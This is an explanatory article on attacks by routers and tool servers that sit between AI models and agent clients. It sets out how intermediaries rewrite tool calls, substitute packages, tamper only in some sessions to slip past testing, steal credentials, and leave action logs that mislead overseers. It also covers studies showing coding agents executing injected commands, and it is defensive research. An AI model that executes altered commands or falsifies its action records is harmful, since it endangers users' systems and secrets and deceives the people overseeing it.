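# Trusting the software between AI models and their tools: attacks on routers and tool servers, and how action logs can be made trustworthy

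## The path of a tool call and the records it leaves

An AI agent combines a language model with software that can run commands, edit files, send messages, and change database entries. The model only produces output, some of which is *tool calls*, structured messages that each name a tool and its arguments. Other software carries out the calls. Each call passes through several programs, often belonging to different companies, before the action happens. Every one of these programs can read the traffic it handles, and many can change it. Anyone who later judges what the agent did depends on the *action log*, a record of the agent's tool calls and their results, which these same programs usually write.

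A malicious or hijacked program on this path can therefore make an agent take an action that was not in its model's output, and can leave a log that looks normal. In 2026 researchers measured such tampering and proposed remedies, including signatures by the company that runs the model, intermediaries that can prove which code they run, signed receipts for individual tool calls, and logs that reveal later changes. The protection each remedy gives depends on where in the path it is applied.

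### The parties on the path

The *agent client* is the program that sends requests to the model, executes the tool calls it receives and returns the results. The *provider* is the company or service that runs the model. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the loop between them for the Claude models. The client sends a request with the user's message and a set of *tool definitions*, which give the name, description and argument format of each tool. If the task needs a tool, the response contains one or more tool calls and a field that gives tool use as the reason for stopping. The client runs the tools, then sends a new request with the original messages, the model's response and the results. The loop repeats until a response has a different reason for stopping, usually that the model has finished.

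The provider never observes the tool running. The client sends it the tool's definition beforehand and the result afterwards, and the model's next step depends on both. A few tools run on the provider's servers instead. Anthropic runs web search and code execution this way, and sends the client an account of what ran and what came back, which the client cannot check.

Many clients send their requests through a *router*, a service that forwards requests and responses between client and provider and can read both. Gateways, proxies and API aggregators are kinds of router. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the router checks the client's credential, picks one of the provider accounts it manages, attaches that account's key, forwards the request, streams the response back and counts usage for billing. A developer gets one address and one key for many models.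 Routers also attract users with lower prices and a way around regional restrictions, according to *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

Luo and colleagues also examined the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large commercial router. A custom model address made sense for 25 of them, which were interactive agents or front ends, and 23 of those 25 accept one or let users supply their own credentials. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* that OpenRouter offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers, and that LiteLLM, an open-source router, has been downloaded over 240 million times from one software registry. These figures show that using a router is ordinary, but they don't measure how much agent traffic passes through routers, because downloads include automated ones and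 an application that accepts a custom address may still connect directly.

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools to agents through this protocol, either on the user's machine or over the internet. According to the specification's page on tools (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the client asks the server for its list of tools, the model selects one, the client sends the call to the server, and the server returns a result.

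An MCP server should see much less than a router does. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets out the principle that the full conversation stays with the application hosting the agent, and each server receives only the context it needs. Intermediaries can also sit between the application and the server. The July 2026 revision of the standard puts the tool's name in a header of each web request, so a gateway can route or authorise a call without opening its body (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

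The service the tool call acts on, such as a package registry, a code host or a payment system, is behind the MCP server. The *overseer* is the person or organisation outside this path that must judge from records what the agent did. This may be a company's security team, an outside auditor or a researcher trying to find out whether a model misbehaved.

### One build repair, hop by hop

A small job for a coding agent passes through all of these parties. Suppose that a software project no longer builds because it needs lodash, a widely used and harmless JavaScript library, and nobody has installed it. (The request and the command below follow an illustration by Xie and colleagues.)

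1. The developer types "fix the failing build". The agent client already has a list of tools from an MCP server on the same machine, and one of those tools runs commands in the project folder. The client puts the developer's message, the tool definitions and the build errors into a request and sends it to a router.
2. The router checks the client's credential, attaches the key of one of its own accounts and forwards the request to the provider.
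3. The model produces a response with two parts: a sentence explaining that a library is missing, and a tool call to run `npm install lodash`.
4. The router passes the response to the client.
5. The client reads the tool call, asks the developer for permission if the developer wants to approve commands, and sends the call to the MCP server.
6. The MCP server runs the command. The package manager npm downloads lodash from a public registry and writes it to the disk.
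7. The output of the command travels back to the client, which includes it in its next request. That request goes through the router to the provider.
8. The model produces another tool call to run the build again. The build succeeds, and the model reports that it has fixed the problem.

Many coding agents have a built-in command tool, in which case the client performs step 6 itself. Either way, the router handles the same content several times, because each new request repeats the conversation so far. By step 8, the router has received the developer's instructions, the build errors, every tool call and the output of every command.

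### Encryption that ends at the router

All of the web connections in this example can use TLS, the encryption behind the padlock in a web browser. TLS keeps a message secret and unaltered between the two ends of a single connection. Where a gateway ends one TLS connection and opens another, TLS cannot guarantee that the client received what the application sent. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), an internet standard for signing web messages, gives this as one reason such signatures are needed.

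A router is this kind of gateway. The client encrypts its request for the router, which decrypts it, reads it and re-encrypts it for the provider. The response returns the same way. During each request, the prompt, the tool calls and their results are readable inside the router. Xie and colleagues stress that such a service normally works this way, and that the client cannot tell whether it has received the provider's exact response or a substitute.

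A "man in the middle" is an attacker who slips into a connection between two parties, and to do so must forge a certificate, break the encryption or divert the traffic. A router needs none of this, since the user chose it and gave it access. According to Luo and colleagues, users agree to let the router read their traffic, but it can also rewrite what their agent executes, which they never agreed to. This is true even if the router's operator is honest, and the client cannot check whether that is the case.

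Encrypting everything from client to provider would shut the router out, but the router has to read at least enough of a request to know where to send it. Luo and colleagues conclude that the provider should sign the parts that matter and leave the routing information readable. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) report in *Your Agent Is Mine* that no provider enforced such a check between model and client as of April 2026. They tested 428 routers and caught nine inserting malicious code.

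### Four things that can differ

When people talk about agents, "what the model did" can mean four things: the response the provider produced, the *delivered response* that reached the client, the action the client or server executed, and the entry in the action log. In the build repair, all four contain the same command. Fu and colleagues separate the first three in their experiments and point out that the produced and delivered responses are the same on a direct connection, so they can differ only when a router sits between the provider and the client.

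Suppose the provider's response names the package lodash, and the router replaces that name with another on the way back. The client installs the other package and logs it. The log accurately records what the client received and did, but an overseer who reads it will conclude that the model picked a bad package, and may retrain or withdraw a model that picked the right one. Conversely, if the model did pick a bad package, its provider could blame the router, and no one could disprove this from the client's log.

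If an attacker controls the client instead, the client can receive the correct call, install another package and log lodash. The produced response, the delivered response and the log entry all agree, and only the action differs. Neither a closer reading of the log nor a provider's signature on the response would reveal the substitution, so the overseer would need evidence from the machine or the registry.

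Luo and colleagues model the router's part of the problem by writing a response as *r* = (*x*, *c*), where *x* is the text a person reads and *c* is the part the client executes. The client should execute *c* only if auth(*c*) = 1, meaning that the model produced it. On a direct connection this condition holds automatically, because nobody else could have put *c* there. Behind a router it may fail, but the client does not check it and executes any *c* in a valid format. *c* can change while *x* stays the same, so a person who reads only *x* will not notice.

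A mismatch does not prove an attack. Routers reformat tool calls for harmless reasons, and a developer may refuse permission, so that a delivered call is never carried out. The overseer needs to know whether the command or its arguments changed, and if so, at which hop.

A log can omit actions even if every entry in it is correct. If the client installed another package and didn't log it, no comparison the overseer can make will reveal the omission. A log is *complete* if it contains every action and the auditor sees all of it. Completeness is harder to establish than the correctness of an entry, because the auditor can't check an entry that is missing.

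### How this differs from prompt injection

Prompt injection, the better-known attack on agents, works by influencing the model. Someone hides instructions in a web page, a document or the output of a tool, and when the model processes that text, it produces a tool call that its user never wanted. A router that rewrites responses changes them after the model has finished, so training the model to resist manipulation does not protect against it.

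After a successful prompt injection, the provider's response, the delivered response, the action and the log entry may all match, because the model itself produced the harmful command. A guarantee that all four match would let an overseer attribute the command to the model with confidence, but it would not show that the command was a good one.

The attacker whom Luo and colleagues consider can replace messages in both directions, so a router could also alter the build errors or the developer's instructions before they reach the provider. The response would then come from the model, but it would answer a request that the client never sent. Their proposed defence therefore signs requests as well as responses.

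### Who writes the log

The usual way to record an agent's actions is to add logging code to the agent, the software that runs it, or a proxy belonging to the operator (the company that runs the agent). According to Figuera's *Notarized Agents* (2026), commercial observability services such as Langfuse and LangSmith collect records from inside the agent's process and assemble them for the agent's owner to inspect. Figuera objects that the code that misbehaves may also be the code that writes the record. A compromised client can omit, alter or invent entries, and an operator with something to hide can edit them before the owner sees them.

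| Where the record is written | What the writer can observe | Who could change or omit entries |
|---|---|---|
| Agent client | Delivered response, calls it sends to tools, results it gets back | The client's operator, or an attacker who controls the client |
| Router | Produced and delivered responses, and results that clients report in later requests | The router's operator, or an intruder |
| Observability service | Whatever the client or router sends it | The sender beforehand, the service afterwards |
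| Provider | Requests that reach it and responses it produces | The provider |
| MCP server or service acted on | Calls that reach it and what it did with them | That server's or service's operator |

None of these writers can observe all four things. The router comes closest on the responses because both versions pass through it, but it also has the most to hide if they differ. An outside observability service is often independent of the client in that another company stores the data, but it has only what the client sent. If a client never reports an installation, the service has no record of it, however carefully it guards its database. An overseer can't rely on MCP itself for a lasting record either, because the July 2026 revision marks the protocol's own logging feature for retirement, though the feature will keep working for at least a year.

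Figuera lists what an owner should be able to demand of a record. Neither the agent nor its operator should be able to forge it, even with full control of the software. The owner should be able to verify it independently and retrieve it later without the agent's help. The operators of any public storage should not be able to read it. It should also come from a party that was present at the action and is separate from the agent. Figuera found no existing system that met all of these demands, but he drew up the list himself and was presenting his own design, which does well against it. His underlying complaint holds regardless of the survey, because a log kept by the client alone gives an overseer no protection against a dishonest client.

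### Hashes, shared keys, signatures and replay

The proposed remedies use a few standard cryptographic tools. One is the *cryptographic hash function*, which turns data of any length into a value of fixed length. The glossary entry *Cryptographic hash function* from NIST, the US standards institute, says it must be infeasible to find an input that produces a given value, or two different inputs that produce the same value. Changing "lodash" to another name in a log entry therefore changes the entry's hash. This reveals the forgery only if the forger cannot also replace the stored hash with one computed from the altered entry.

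A shared-key authentication code closes that loophole by adding a secret key. The common form is HMAC, which NIST's *Hash-Based Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* defines as a code that uses a key with a hash function. Only someone with the key can compute a valid code for a message, but whoever checks the code needs the same key and so, as Backman and colleagues warn, can produce valid codes too. Two parties who trust each other can therefore use an HMAC to detect interference from outside, but not to settle a dispute between themselves. If a client and a router share a key, an overseer who finds a valid code on a tool call cannot tell which of the two made it.

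A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The signer signs with a private key and keeps it secret. Others can use the matching public key to check the signature but not to create one. According to NIST's entry *digital signature*, a signature provides evidence of who signed the data and that it is unchanged, and prevents the signer from plausibly denying it later. Anyone can still read the signed text. The text may also be false, since a compromised client can put a valid signature on an invented log entry. A signature protects only the parts of a message that it covers. An attacker can change the rest, and can change everything if the recipient never checks the signature or accepts the wrong party's key.

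*Replay* is the reuse of a genuine signed message at another time or in another place. If a provider signed only the tool call to install lodash, a router could deliver the same call the next day, in a different project, and the signature would still verify. Backman and colleagues recommend that the signature cover enough of the surrounding message to distinguish it from similar ones. They also suggest adding an expiry time and a nonce, which is a value the signer uses only once so that the recipient can recognise a repeat.

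## Routers that alter responses or steal secrets

Routers range from gateways run by large cloud companies to anonymous resellers that may close within months. The best evidence of actual harm comes from resellers that offer expensive models at a fraction of the official price.

### The market for resold access

People use routers to get low prices and avoid regional restrictions. A router can also switch to another model when one fails and spread requests over several providers, according to Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a detailed summary of the paper by Liu and colleagues.

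Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which they define as services that sell access to a company's models with their own credentials, get around the company's regional limits and do not disclose where they send requests. To find these services, they searched code published with papers from two AI conferences for projects that had replaced an official provider's address with another one. Of 92 projects that used language models over the internet, 21 relied on at least one shadow API. A search for the same addresses in other public code brought the total to 17 services and 187 research papers. Individuals who did not make their identity clear ran 15 of the 17 services. Only one had a valid company registration, and four had closed by the time of writing.

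Qian (2026), in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes how this market works for Anthropic's Claude models in China, where people call the resellers "transfer stations". Anthropic doesn't sell to users in China. In September 2025 it also excluded companies more than half owned by firms based in unsupported regions, and in April 2026 it began asking some users for a government ID and a live selfie. A transfer station has a server outside China, takes payment through Chinese payment apps and forwards each request as if it were its own. Stations commonly charge one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, the units of text by which providers bill. Qian puts the discount at 70 to 90%.

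Few businesses in this market do everything themselves. Account merchants supply the Claude accounts, the transfer station pools them and sells access, and smaller resellers buy that access wholesale and sell it on. Qian reports that prices are low because some accounts use free trial credit or flat-rate subscriptions shared by many customers, and others come from stolen credit cards. Some stations also swap in a cheaper model or inflate the number of tokens they bill.

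Operators may also make money from their customers' logs. A coding agent's traffic contains real engineering problems and working solutions, which are useful for training other models. Several Chinese developers claim that transfer stations make their real profit from these logs and sell cheap access mainly to attract customers. Qian could not verify whether operators systematically collect and sell logs, or who buys them.

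Setting up such a service takes little technical work, because the software is free. Most resellers use one-api or its offshoot new-api, according to Willison (2026), a software developer summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard. Both are legitimate open-source products for spreading requests over a pool of accounts. Of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues found, 11 run on software from this family. Another template, Sub2API, has per-user limits, an administrator's dashboard and support for a payment system. Its project page carries advertisements for commercial relay services.

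The trade exists outside China too. Okta, which sells login and identity software, describes in *Inside the underground market for AI access* a reseller called Poison Claude, whose configuration error revealed nearly 900 active users. Still, Okta reports that Chinese-language offers appear to be more numerous and much larger in scale than English-language ones.

### Four kinds of harm

Liu and colleagues define two main classes of attack, in which a router either changes what the client receives or copies secrets. They also define two variants of the first class that are harder to detect.

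- **Altered tool call.** The router changes the arguments of a tool call, and the client receives the attacker's command in place of the model's. The tool's name and the format remain valid, so the client has no obvious reason to reject the message.
- **Substituted dependency.** The command is still an ordinary installation, but it names a package that the attacker controls. Replacing lodash in the build repair would be an attack of this kind. The package stays on the machine, where later sessions can use it even if the developer has since stopped using the router.
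- **Selective alteration.** The router forwards most traffic unchanged and tampers only in some sessions.
- **Theft of secrets.** The router changes nothing and keeps a copy of any passwords or keys it finds. It also has access to the prompts, the files the agent reads and any settings from the developer's machine that appear in the conversation.

These attacks leave different evidence for an overseer. When a router alters a response, the client's log contains the false command, which the overseer could compare with the provider's copy of the response. If the router only steals a secret, the log is correct and matches the provider's copy, so the first sign may be unexplained activity in the account that the stolen key opens. Crosley notes that a provider's signature on responses would not prevent theft, because the router reads the secret on its way to the provider.

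### The test of 428 routers

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 routers on Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese online marketplaces, and from shops hosted by Shopify. They collected another 400 free routers from public online communities. They ran the same four-stage test on every router, which Crosley describes from the paper's full text.

The researchers registered an account with the router, then connected a coding agent to it. They gave the agent randomly selected tasks, some of their own and some from TerminalBench 2.0, a public set of command-line exercises. These tasks lead an agent to run commands, install packages and edit files, as it would in real work. The researchers ran every tool call the router returned in a sandbox, an isolated environment that recorded unexpected network connections, changes to files and unusual processes. A separate AI agent then reviewed the suspicious cases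 and classified each as harmless rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

The researchers also let the routers see decoy secrets, including credentials for Amazon's cloud service (AWS) and the private key to a wallet holding a small amount of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The researchers owned both, so any use by someone else meant the secret had leaked.

They counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or dependency that an attacker controlled. Reformatting a call did not count. They counted a router as touching an AWS credential only if the credential had passed through it and someone later used that credential on AWS.

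| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Injected it only selectively (included in the row above) | 0 observed | 2 |
| Touched a decoy AWS credential | 0 observed | 17 |
| Drained the decoy Ethereum wallet | 0 observed | 1 |

The loss from the wallet was under $50. Adding up the rows does not give the total number of bad routers, because one router can both alter calls and steal secrets.

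The paid sample is too small to compare with the free one. One of the 28 paid routers injected code (3.6%), as did eight of the 400 free ones (2%). If the 28 were a random sample of paid routers, a 95% confidence interval for the share that inject code would run from about 0.1% to 18%. The absence of credential theft among the paid routers is also weak evidence. If paid routers touched decoy credentials as often as free ones did, a sample of 28 would still include no cases about 30% of the time. Liu and colleagues conclude only that paying for access makes the service more stable and does not prove that tool calls arrive unchanged.

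The injection result is the more direct of the two main findings because the researchers saw the altered command itself. The AWS result shows that a secret leaked somewhere along the route, but the router's operator may not have taken it, because routers often forward requests to other routers that can read the same text. It is therefore safer to treat 17 as the number of routes on which someone stole a credential than as the number of dishonest operators.

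### What a clean test can show

The two selective routers are a problem for anyone who wants to check a router before using it. If a router alters a fraction *p* of sessions, chosen at random, the chance that *n* test sessions all come back clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300 this is about 5%, so 300 clean sessions would be fairly good evidence that the router tampers with less than 1% of sessions.

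This reasoning fails if the router chooses which sessions to tamper with based on some feature of the user or the work. If no test session has that feature, every test will come back clean, however many sessions the tester runs. One of the two selective routers that Liu and colleagues caught worked this way. The other forwarded everything unchanged at first and tampered only later, so only a long enough test could expose it. The researchers warn that any of the routers may have had other conditions for tampering that their tests never met, and that "no fixed-length client test can guarantee that the router is benign".

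A later study found no injection. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 routers that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. In two rounds, 11 to 18 days apart, they sent harmless requests for code and installation instructions and screened the answers for suspicious packages, addresses and commands. The screening flagged 91 of the 3,332 responses that came through the routers. The researchers reviewed these by hand and found that all were harmless.

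If the responses were independent of each other, this would put the rate of confirmable injections below 0.09% with 95% confidence. Wu and colleagues don't treat this as proof of safety, because the screening may have missed some injections and repeated requests to the same router are not really independent. The requests also contained no secrets or long conversations, and the researchers never executed a tool call, so nothing in the test would have triggered a router that attacks only when a real agent is at work.

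This result is consistent with the earlier one. Liu and colleagues caught 9 of 428 routers, or 2.1%. Even if the same rate held among the services Wu and colleagues tested, and the two methods were equally sensitive, a test of 20 services would find no injecting router about two times in three. The samples also come from different parts of the market. Wu and colleagues required an English interface, payment by card or PayPal and a minimum deposit of no more than $15, which excludes many of the sellers that Liu and colleagues used. Wu and colleagues warn against pooling the two sets of rates.

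They did find another fault in the tool calls. In their requests for Claude Opus 5, they declared a tool that did nothing and told the model not to use it. In the first round, four routers still returned a total of 30 calls to this tool, 24 of them from one router. The official service returned none. In the second round, no router returned any. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the routers had inserted the calls, the model had ignored the instruction, or a conversion between message formats had gone wrong. The change between rounds is another reason to be cautious about any single test, since an operator can change suppliers or software the day after a router passes.

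### How honest routers expose their users

An honest router operator may still send customers' traffic to someone malicious. Liu and colleagues give the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on Taobao. The reseller buys from a larger aggregator, which sends its requests through OpenRouter, which passes them to the company running the model. All four services can read the whole request, but the developer chose only the first and cannot see the others. If one of them alters a response, the services between it and the developer will pass it on as genuine.

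To test how easily an outsider could enter such a chain, the researchers ran two studies with bait. In the first, they leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where router operators are active. Other people used the key to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4. The traffic included more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and at least one of them exposed several credentials to the researchers.

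The researchers could not always establish who had used the key. A router's operator might have added it to a pool, an unrelated person might have used it directly, or it might have entered a longer chain of resellers. The study therefore doesn't measure how many routers use leaked keys, but it does show that when a router uses one, the key's holder can read the traffic that the router's customers send with it.

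In the second study, the researchers used common open-source templates to set up decoy routers with weak security on 20 web domains and 20 other internet addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Much of this may have been routine scanning that any exposed server attracts, but some visitors then began using the decoys as suppliers for services that had real customers.

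The decoys then processed about 2 billion tokens. The researchers could have read 99 different credentials in the traffic, which came from 440 Codex sessions on 398 projects or machines. The people running these sessions had no way of knowing that their work was passing through a research decoy. The researchers kept only summary data and scrambled identifiers.

They judged that a malicious router in the decoys' position could have inserted a command into any of the 440 sessions. In 401 of them (91%), the agent was running tool calls without asking a person for approval, so an attacker would not have needed to act selectively. The 91% covers only Codex users whose requests reached a badly secured relay, and developers who pay OpenAI directly may have different habits.

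Criminals could run the same kind of relay with less restraint. They could also break into an honest operator's router, as attackers did with LiteLLM in March 2026.

Chains of routers also make the provider's records less useful to an overseer. According to Qian, a provider that receives a request through a transfer station sees the station's internet address, not the user's. The request arrives under one of the station's pooled accounts, mixed with other customers' requests. To compare the client's log with the provider's, a developer would first need to know which account carried each request, and only the resellers may know that.

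### What the sample leaves out

Most of the routers in the field test came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Free routers made up 93% of the sample and ran mainly on two templates, Sub2API and new-api. The study excluded corporate gateways and invitation-only services. It mentions OpenRouter and LiteLLM as examples of routers but did not test them.

The omitted part of the market is large. In *Augusto Marietti, CEO of Kong, on the end of tokenmaxxing*, an interview for the investment-research firm Sacra, Asplund puts OpenRouter's annualised revenue at $50 million in June 2026, up from $10 million in July 2025. He also describes gateways from Cloudflare and Vercel that give start-ups access to many models with one key and one bill. A test that counts each router once gives an obscure free service the same weight as OpenRouter, so 2.1% of routers does not mean 2.1% of agent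 traffic.

A large router has the same technical power over a tool call as a small one, but there are reasons to expect the large companies to behave better. Zhang and colleagues excluded OpenRouter from their list of shadow APIs because it discloses where it sends requests, and Qian contrasts the transfer stations with aggregators that work under open agreements with the providers. A registered company that altered its customers' commands would risk lawsuits and the loss of its business, whereas an anonymous reseller can reopen under a new name. These are arguments about incentives, and the field test provides no measurements to support them.

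The counts for the 428 routers are best read as minimums, because Liu and colleagues left out cases they considered only potentially malicious and could not trigger every condition under which a router might act. A mistaken classification could make a count too high, but requiring that an attacker control the new command or package makes this less likely.

The theft figures probably miss more cases than the injection figures. A decoy credential reveals theft only when someone uses it. An operator who recognised the decoy, saved it for later or sold it to someone who had not yet tried it would not appear among the 17. The count would also miss an operator who ignored the keys but kept the source code and prompts, because customers cannot detect that copying.

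## What coding agents do with an altered response

A false tool call does no harm until the agent client executes it, and a coding agent's permission settings or a sandbox might stop it first. Liu and colleagues measured only whether such calls reached the client, not whether the client executed them. They built a research router that altered tool calls and connected four clients to it: Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and OpenCode. According to Crosley, they sent 1,000 requests through each client for every type of attack, and none of the four checked whether a response matched the provider's. Altered commands arrived in a valid format every time, and substituted packages did so in 99.6% of cases.

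In July 2026, Fu and colleagues published an experiment that follows the altered call through to execution. They tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Cursor.

### One altered response in each run

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so a difference between normal and tampered runs could be due to chance. To avoid this, Fu and colleagues first ran each task through an honest router and recorded every response from the provider. In later runs, the router replayed the recording but altered the response at one randomly chosen turn. Every run started from the same copy of the project in an isolated container. If the agent then acted differently, the alteration was the likely cause.

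For the tasks, the researchers picked three real bug reports at random from SWE-bench Lite, a public collection of software problems with tests for the solutions. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 for each of four aims: running hostile code, adding bugs to the project, stealing private data and bringing in a compromised dependency. Of these, 277 ran shell commands, 74 created files and 49 edited existing files. The researchers inserted the calls at four levels of subtlety. Testing one agent at one level took 1,200 runs, one for each combination of malicious call and task.

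Their main measure is the *defence success rate*:

defence success rate = malicious calls denied ÷ malicious calls injected

An injected call counts as denied only if something stops it before execution. The denial rate was 0% for all four agents at all four levels, across 19,200 runs in total.

In one run the agent was fixing a false alarm in SQLFluff, a program that checks database code. On the fourth turn the router inserted an unrelated command that fetched and ran outside code. The agent executed it without any review and carried on. Fu and colleagues note that the record of the run, which an overseer would have had to rely on to judge it, still looked like plausible debugging work.

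### Why the permission settings did not help

Those runs used permissive settings, in which the agents execute tool calls without asking. Fu and colleagues then tried other settings, including modes meant only for planning and modes in which a model reviews actions before they run. The defence success rate was 0% in all ten settings they tested, four for Claude Code and two for each of the other agents.

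Claude Code's plan mode is supposed to be read-only, but in the paper's tests only an instruction in the prompt enforced this. That instruction can restrain only the model. If the router adds a tool call, the client executes it because no rule in the client's code forbids it.

The other reason is that automated review went through the same router as everything else. The client asked a model whether an action was safe, but a router that can rewrite a command can also rewrite the model's verdict. Fu and colleagues don't report how often a reviewer approved a malicious call and how often its objection failed to reach the client. The 0% therefore shows that this arrangement failed, but it is weak evidence about the reviewers' judgement.

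Neither reason obviously applies to Claude Code's acceptEdits mode, which automatically approves changes to files. More than two-thirds of the injected calls were shell commands, and the paper does not explain why this mode allowed them too.

Fu and colleagues also excluded Claude Code's default mode, because it repeatedly asks a person for approval and they wanted to measure automated behaviour. A careful developer might have refused some of the 400 calls. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39% of the plans they are shown but only 3% of requests to permit a single action. The 3% suggests that approval is close to routine, but it doesn't measure how many malicious commands people would miss, since most requests are presumably harmless. Users have little to approve in the 25% of interactive sessions that start in the mode that bypasses permissions.

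Auto mode, which Anthropic has announced as the new default, is one of the settings in which Fu and colleagues measured 0%. It replaces routine permission prompts with a classifier that reviews tool calls. Users can also write rules that deny particular actions. Anthropic says the client applies these rules before it consults the classifier, and according to its guide to permission modes, they block those actions in every mode, even when the user has bypassed permissions. A router can't override a deny rule, because the client enforces it, but the rule stops only actions that its author anticipated. Fu and colleagues did not test deny rules, so their result does not show that clients are unable to refuse actions.

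### Allowlists and an outside reviewer

Fu and colleagues next added two checks of their own to Claude Code, again in the mode that bypasses permissions. One was an allowlist of approved internet domains and software packages. The client extracts the domains and package names from a tool call and refuses the call if any is not on the list. The check is fast and needs no model.

In the other check, a separate model reviewed the pending call over a direct connection to its provider, so the router could not interfere. It received a short description of the task and the most recent tool calls, and judged what the new call would do. The first stage of review leaned heavily towards blocking, and the second reconsidered the blocked calls. The researchers tried four models as reviewers.

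| Check | Injected calls stopped | Share of all blocked calls that were benign |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 30.8–44.1% | 29.7–43.9% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.8–64.4% | 21.1–25.9% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.1–62.1% | 9.0–14.3% |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 40.3–49.9% | 41.0–53.2% |
| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.8–64.0% | 14.9–20.4% |

Each range covers the four levels of subtlety. Even the best reviewer let through more than a third of the malicious calls, and reviewers generally did worse on subtler alterations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, stopped 64.4% of the crudest alterations and 39.8% of the subtlest.

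The allowlist is weak partly because it can flag only unfamiliar domains or packages, and a malicious call that adds a bug to a file may contain neither. Edits to existing files also never reached the reviewers, because they didn't trigger a review. These edits made up 49 of the 400 malicious calls, so even a reviewer with perfect judgement could have stopped at most about 88%.

The allowlist's spread of 13 points is harder to explain, and the paper gives no reason for it. The check doesn't use the text around a command, and the 400 malicious calls were the same at every level, so its results should hardly have varied. Differences of this size between levels may therefore have a cause other than subtlety.

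The last column of the table gives the share of blocked calls that were benign. This differs from a false-alarm rate because it depends on how many malicious calls there were to block, and every run contained one malicious call. On an honest router, all blocked calls would be benign, whichever reviewer the client used. The raw counts give a better idea of the nuisance. At its worst level, Kimi-2.7 Code blocked 582 benign calls in 1,200 runs, roughly one in every two runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash at its best blocked 74, or one in every 16.

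An outside reviewer also needs a connection that bypasses the router. A user who can reach a trustworthy provider directly could often send the agent's own requests that way and avoid the problem. An outside reviewer makes most sense for someone who needs the router for one model but can reach another without it.

### A finished task says little about the path

Many developers judge an agent by whether it fixed the bug. To find out whether tampering would show in the outcome, Fu and colleagues ran Claude Code with four models behind the router and compared task success with and without an injected call, the least subtle kind of alteration. Claude Code executed every injected call with all four models. Success fell by 0.91 percentage points with each of the two DeepSeek models, by 7.27 points with Kimi-2.7 Code and by 7.28 with Qwen3.6-Plus. Runs lengthened by an average of 0.3 to 2.1 turns,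 depending on the model.

An overseer can learn little about tampering from a task's success. Suppose an agent normally completes 80% of its tasks, tampering lowers this to 73%, and the overseer puts the chance of tampering in a given session at 10%. If the task succeeds, that estimate should fall only to about 9.2%. If tampering lowered the completion rate by just 0.9 points, the estimate would barely change.

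Testing the finished code is not much better when the attacker aims to weaken the code itself. Luo and colleagues altered the code that agents wrote for real bug fixes in Django, a popular web framework. In 69.0% of cases, the result passed the project's public tests but failed a hidden security test. On APPS, a large set of programming exercises, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakened behaviour. Public tests mostly check whether a program does its job, which an insecure program can still do. Luo and colleagues also tried detectors that search the content of a response for signs of malice, but these caught only about 30% of the alterations on coding tasks.

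### Three tasks, one run per case

Of Fu and colleagues' results, the 0% is the most likely to generalise, because it follows from how the clients work. A client that cannot check where a tool call came from, and has no rule against its content, will execute it whatever the task. Testing more tasks would probably not change this result, though a different client or a stricter configuration could.

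The percentages for the added checks are less certain. They come from one agent running one model on three tasks, and the researchers ran each combination of task and malicious call only once. They also wrote the malicious calls themselves and gave each of the four aims equal weight, whereas real attackers might prefer the kinds of call that an allowlist catches, or the kinds it misses. Fu and colleagues say their numbers depend on the configuration and warn against treating them as universal.

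The task-success figures are the least well supported because they come from only three tasks, so a drop of 0.9 points could easily be chance. All four models in this comparison come from Chinese developers. The paper gives no comparable figures for Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, which many Claude Code and Codex users would be reaching through the router.

Replay also has a drawback. After the altered turn, the router went back to the recorded responses, which could not reflect the change. A live model might have noticed an unfamiliar command in the conversation and warned the developer. The command would already have run by then, but the warning would have given an overseer a reason to investigate.

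### A gate and an anomaly detector

Liu and colleagues also tested defences that a client can use without the provider's help, and one did far better than the allowlist above. This gate blocks shell commands by default if they fetch from an unlisted domain or install an unlisted package. Crosley reports that the researchers tried it on 1,000 benign commands, 500 altered commands and 500 substituted dependencies. It stopped every malicious sample and blocked 1.0% of the benign commands. All the false alarms were installers from mirror sites missing from the list.

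The gap between 100% and 30.8–44.1% comes largely from differences in what the two studies tested. Liu and colleagues generated samples with changed commands or changed package names, which are what the gate looks for. The 400 calls in the other study included file changes and other actions that such a gate is not designed to judge. The gate stopped nothing when Liu and colleagues tested it against an attacker who knew how it worked. They consider it the strongest control that users can deploy immediately, but only as a coarse filter for obvious cases.

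How well the gate works also depends on what its list contains. Crosley points out that the paper describes the gate in two ways, once with a list of domains only and once with a list that also includes packages. A gate that checks only domains would miss a substituted dependency, because the false package comes from the same registry as the real one. In the build repair, such a gate would allow `npm install` with another package name in place of lodash.

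Liu and colleagues also tried anomaly screening, which scores each tool call by features such as risky shell patterns and how random its arguments look. It flagged 89.0% of the plainly altered commands, 50.0% of the substituted dependencies and 50.9% of the selective alterations. It also flagged 6.7% of benign calls. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught 43.5% of the plainly altered commands and almost none of the substituted dependencies, because an install command with one name changed looks like any other install command.

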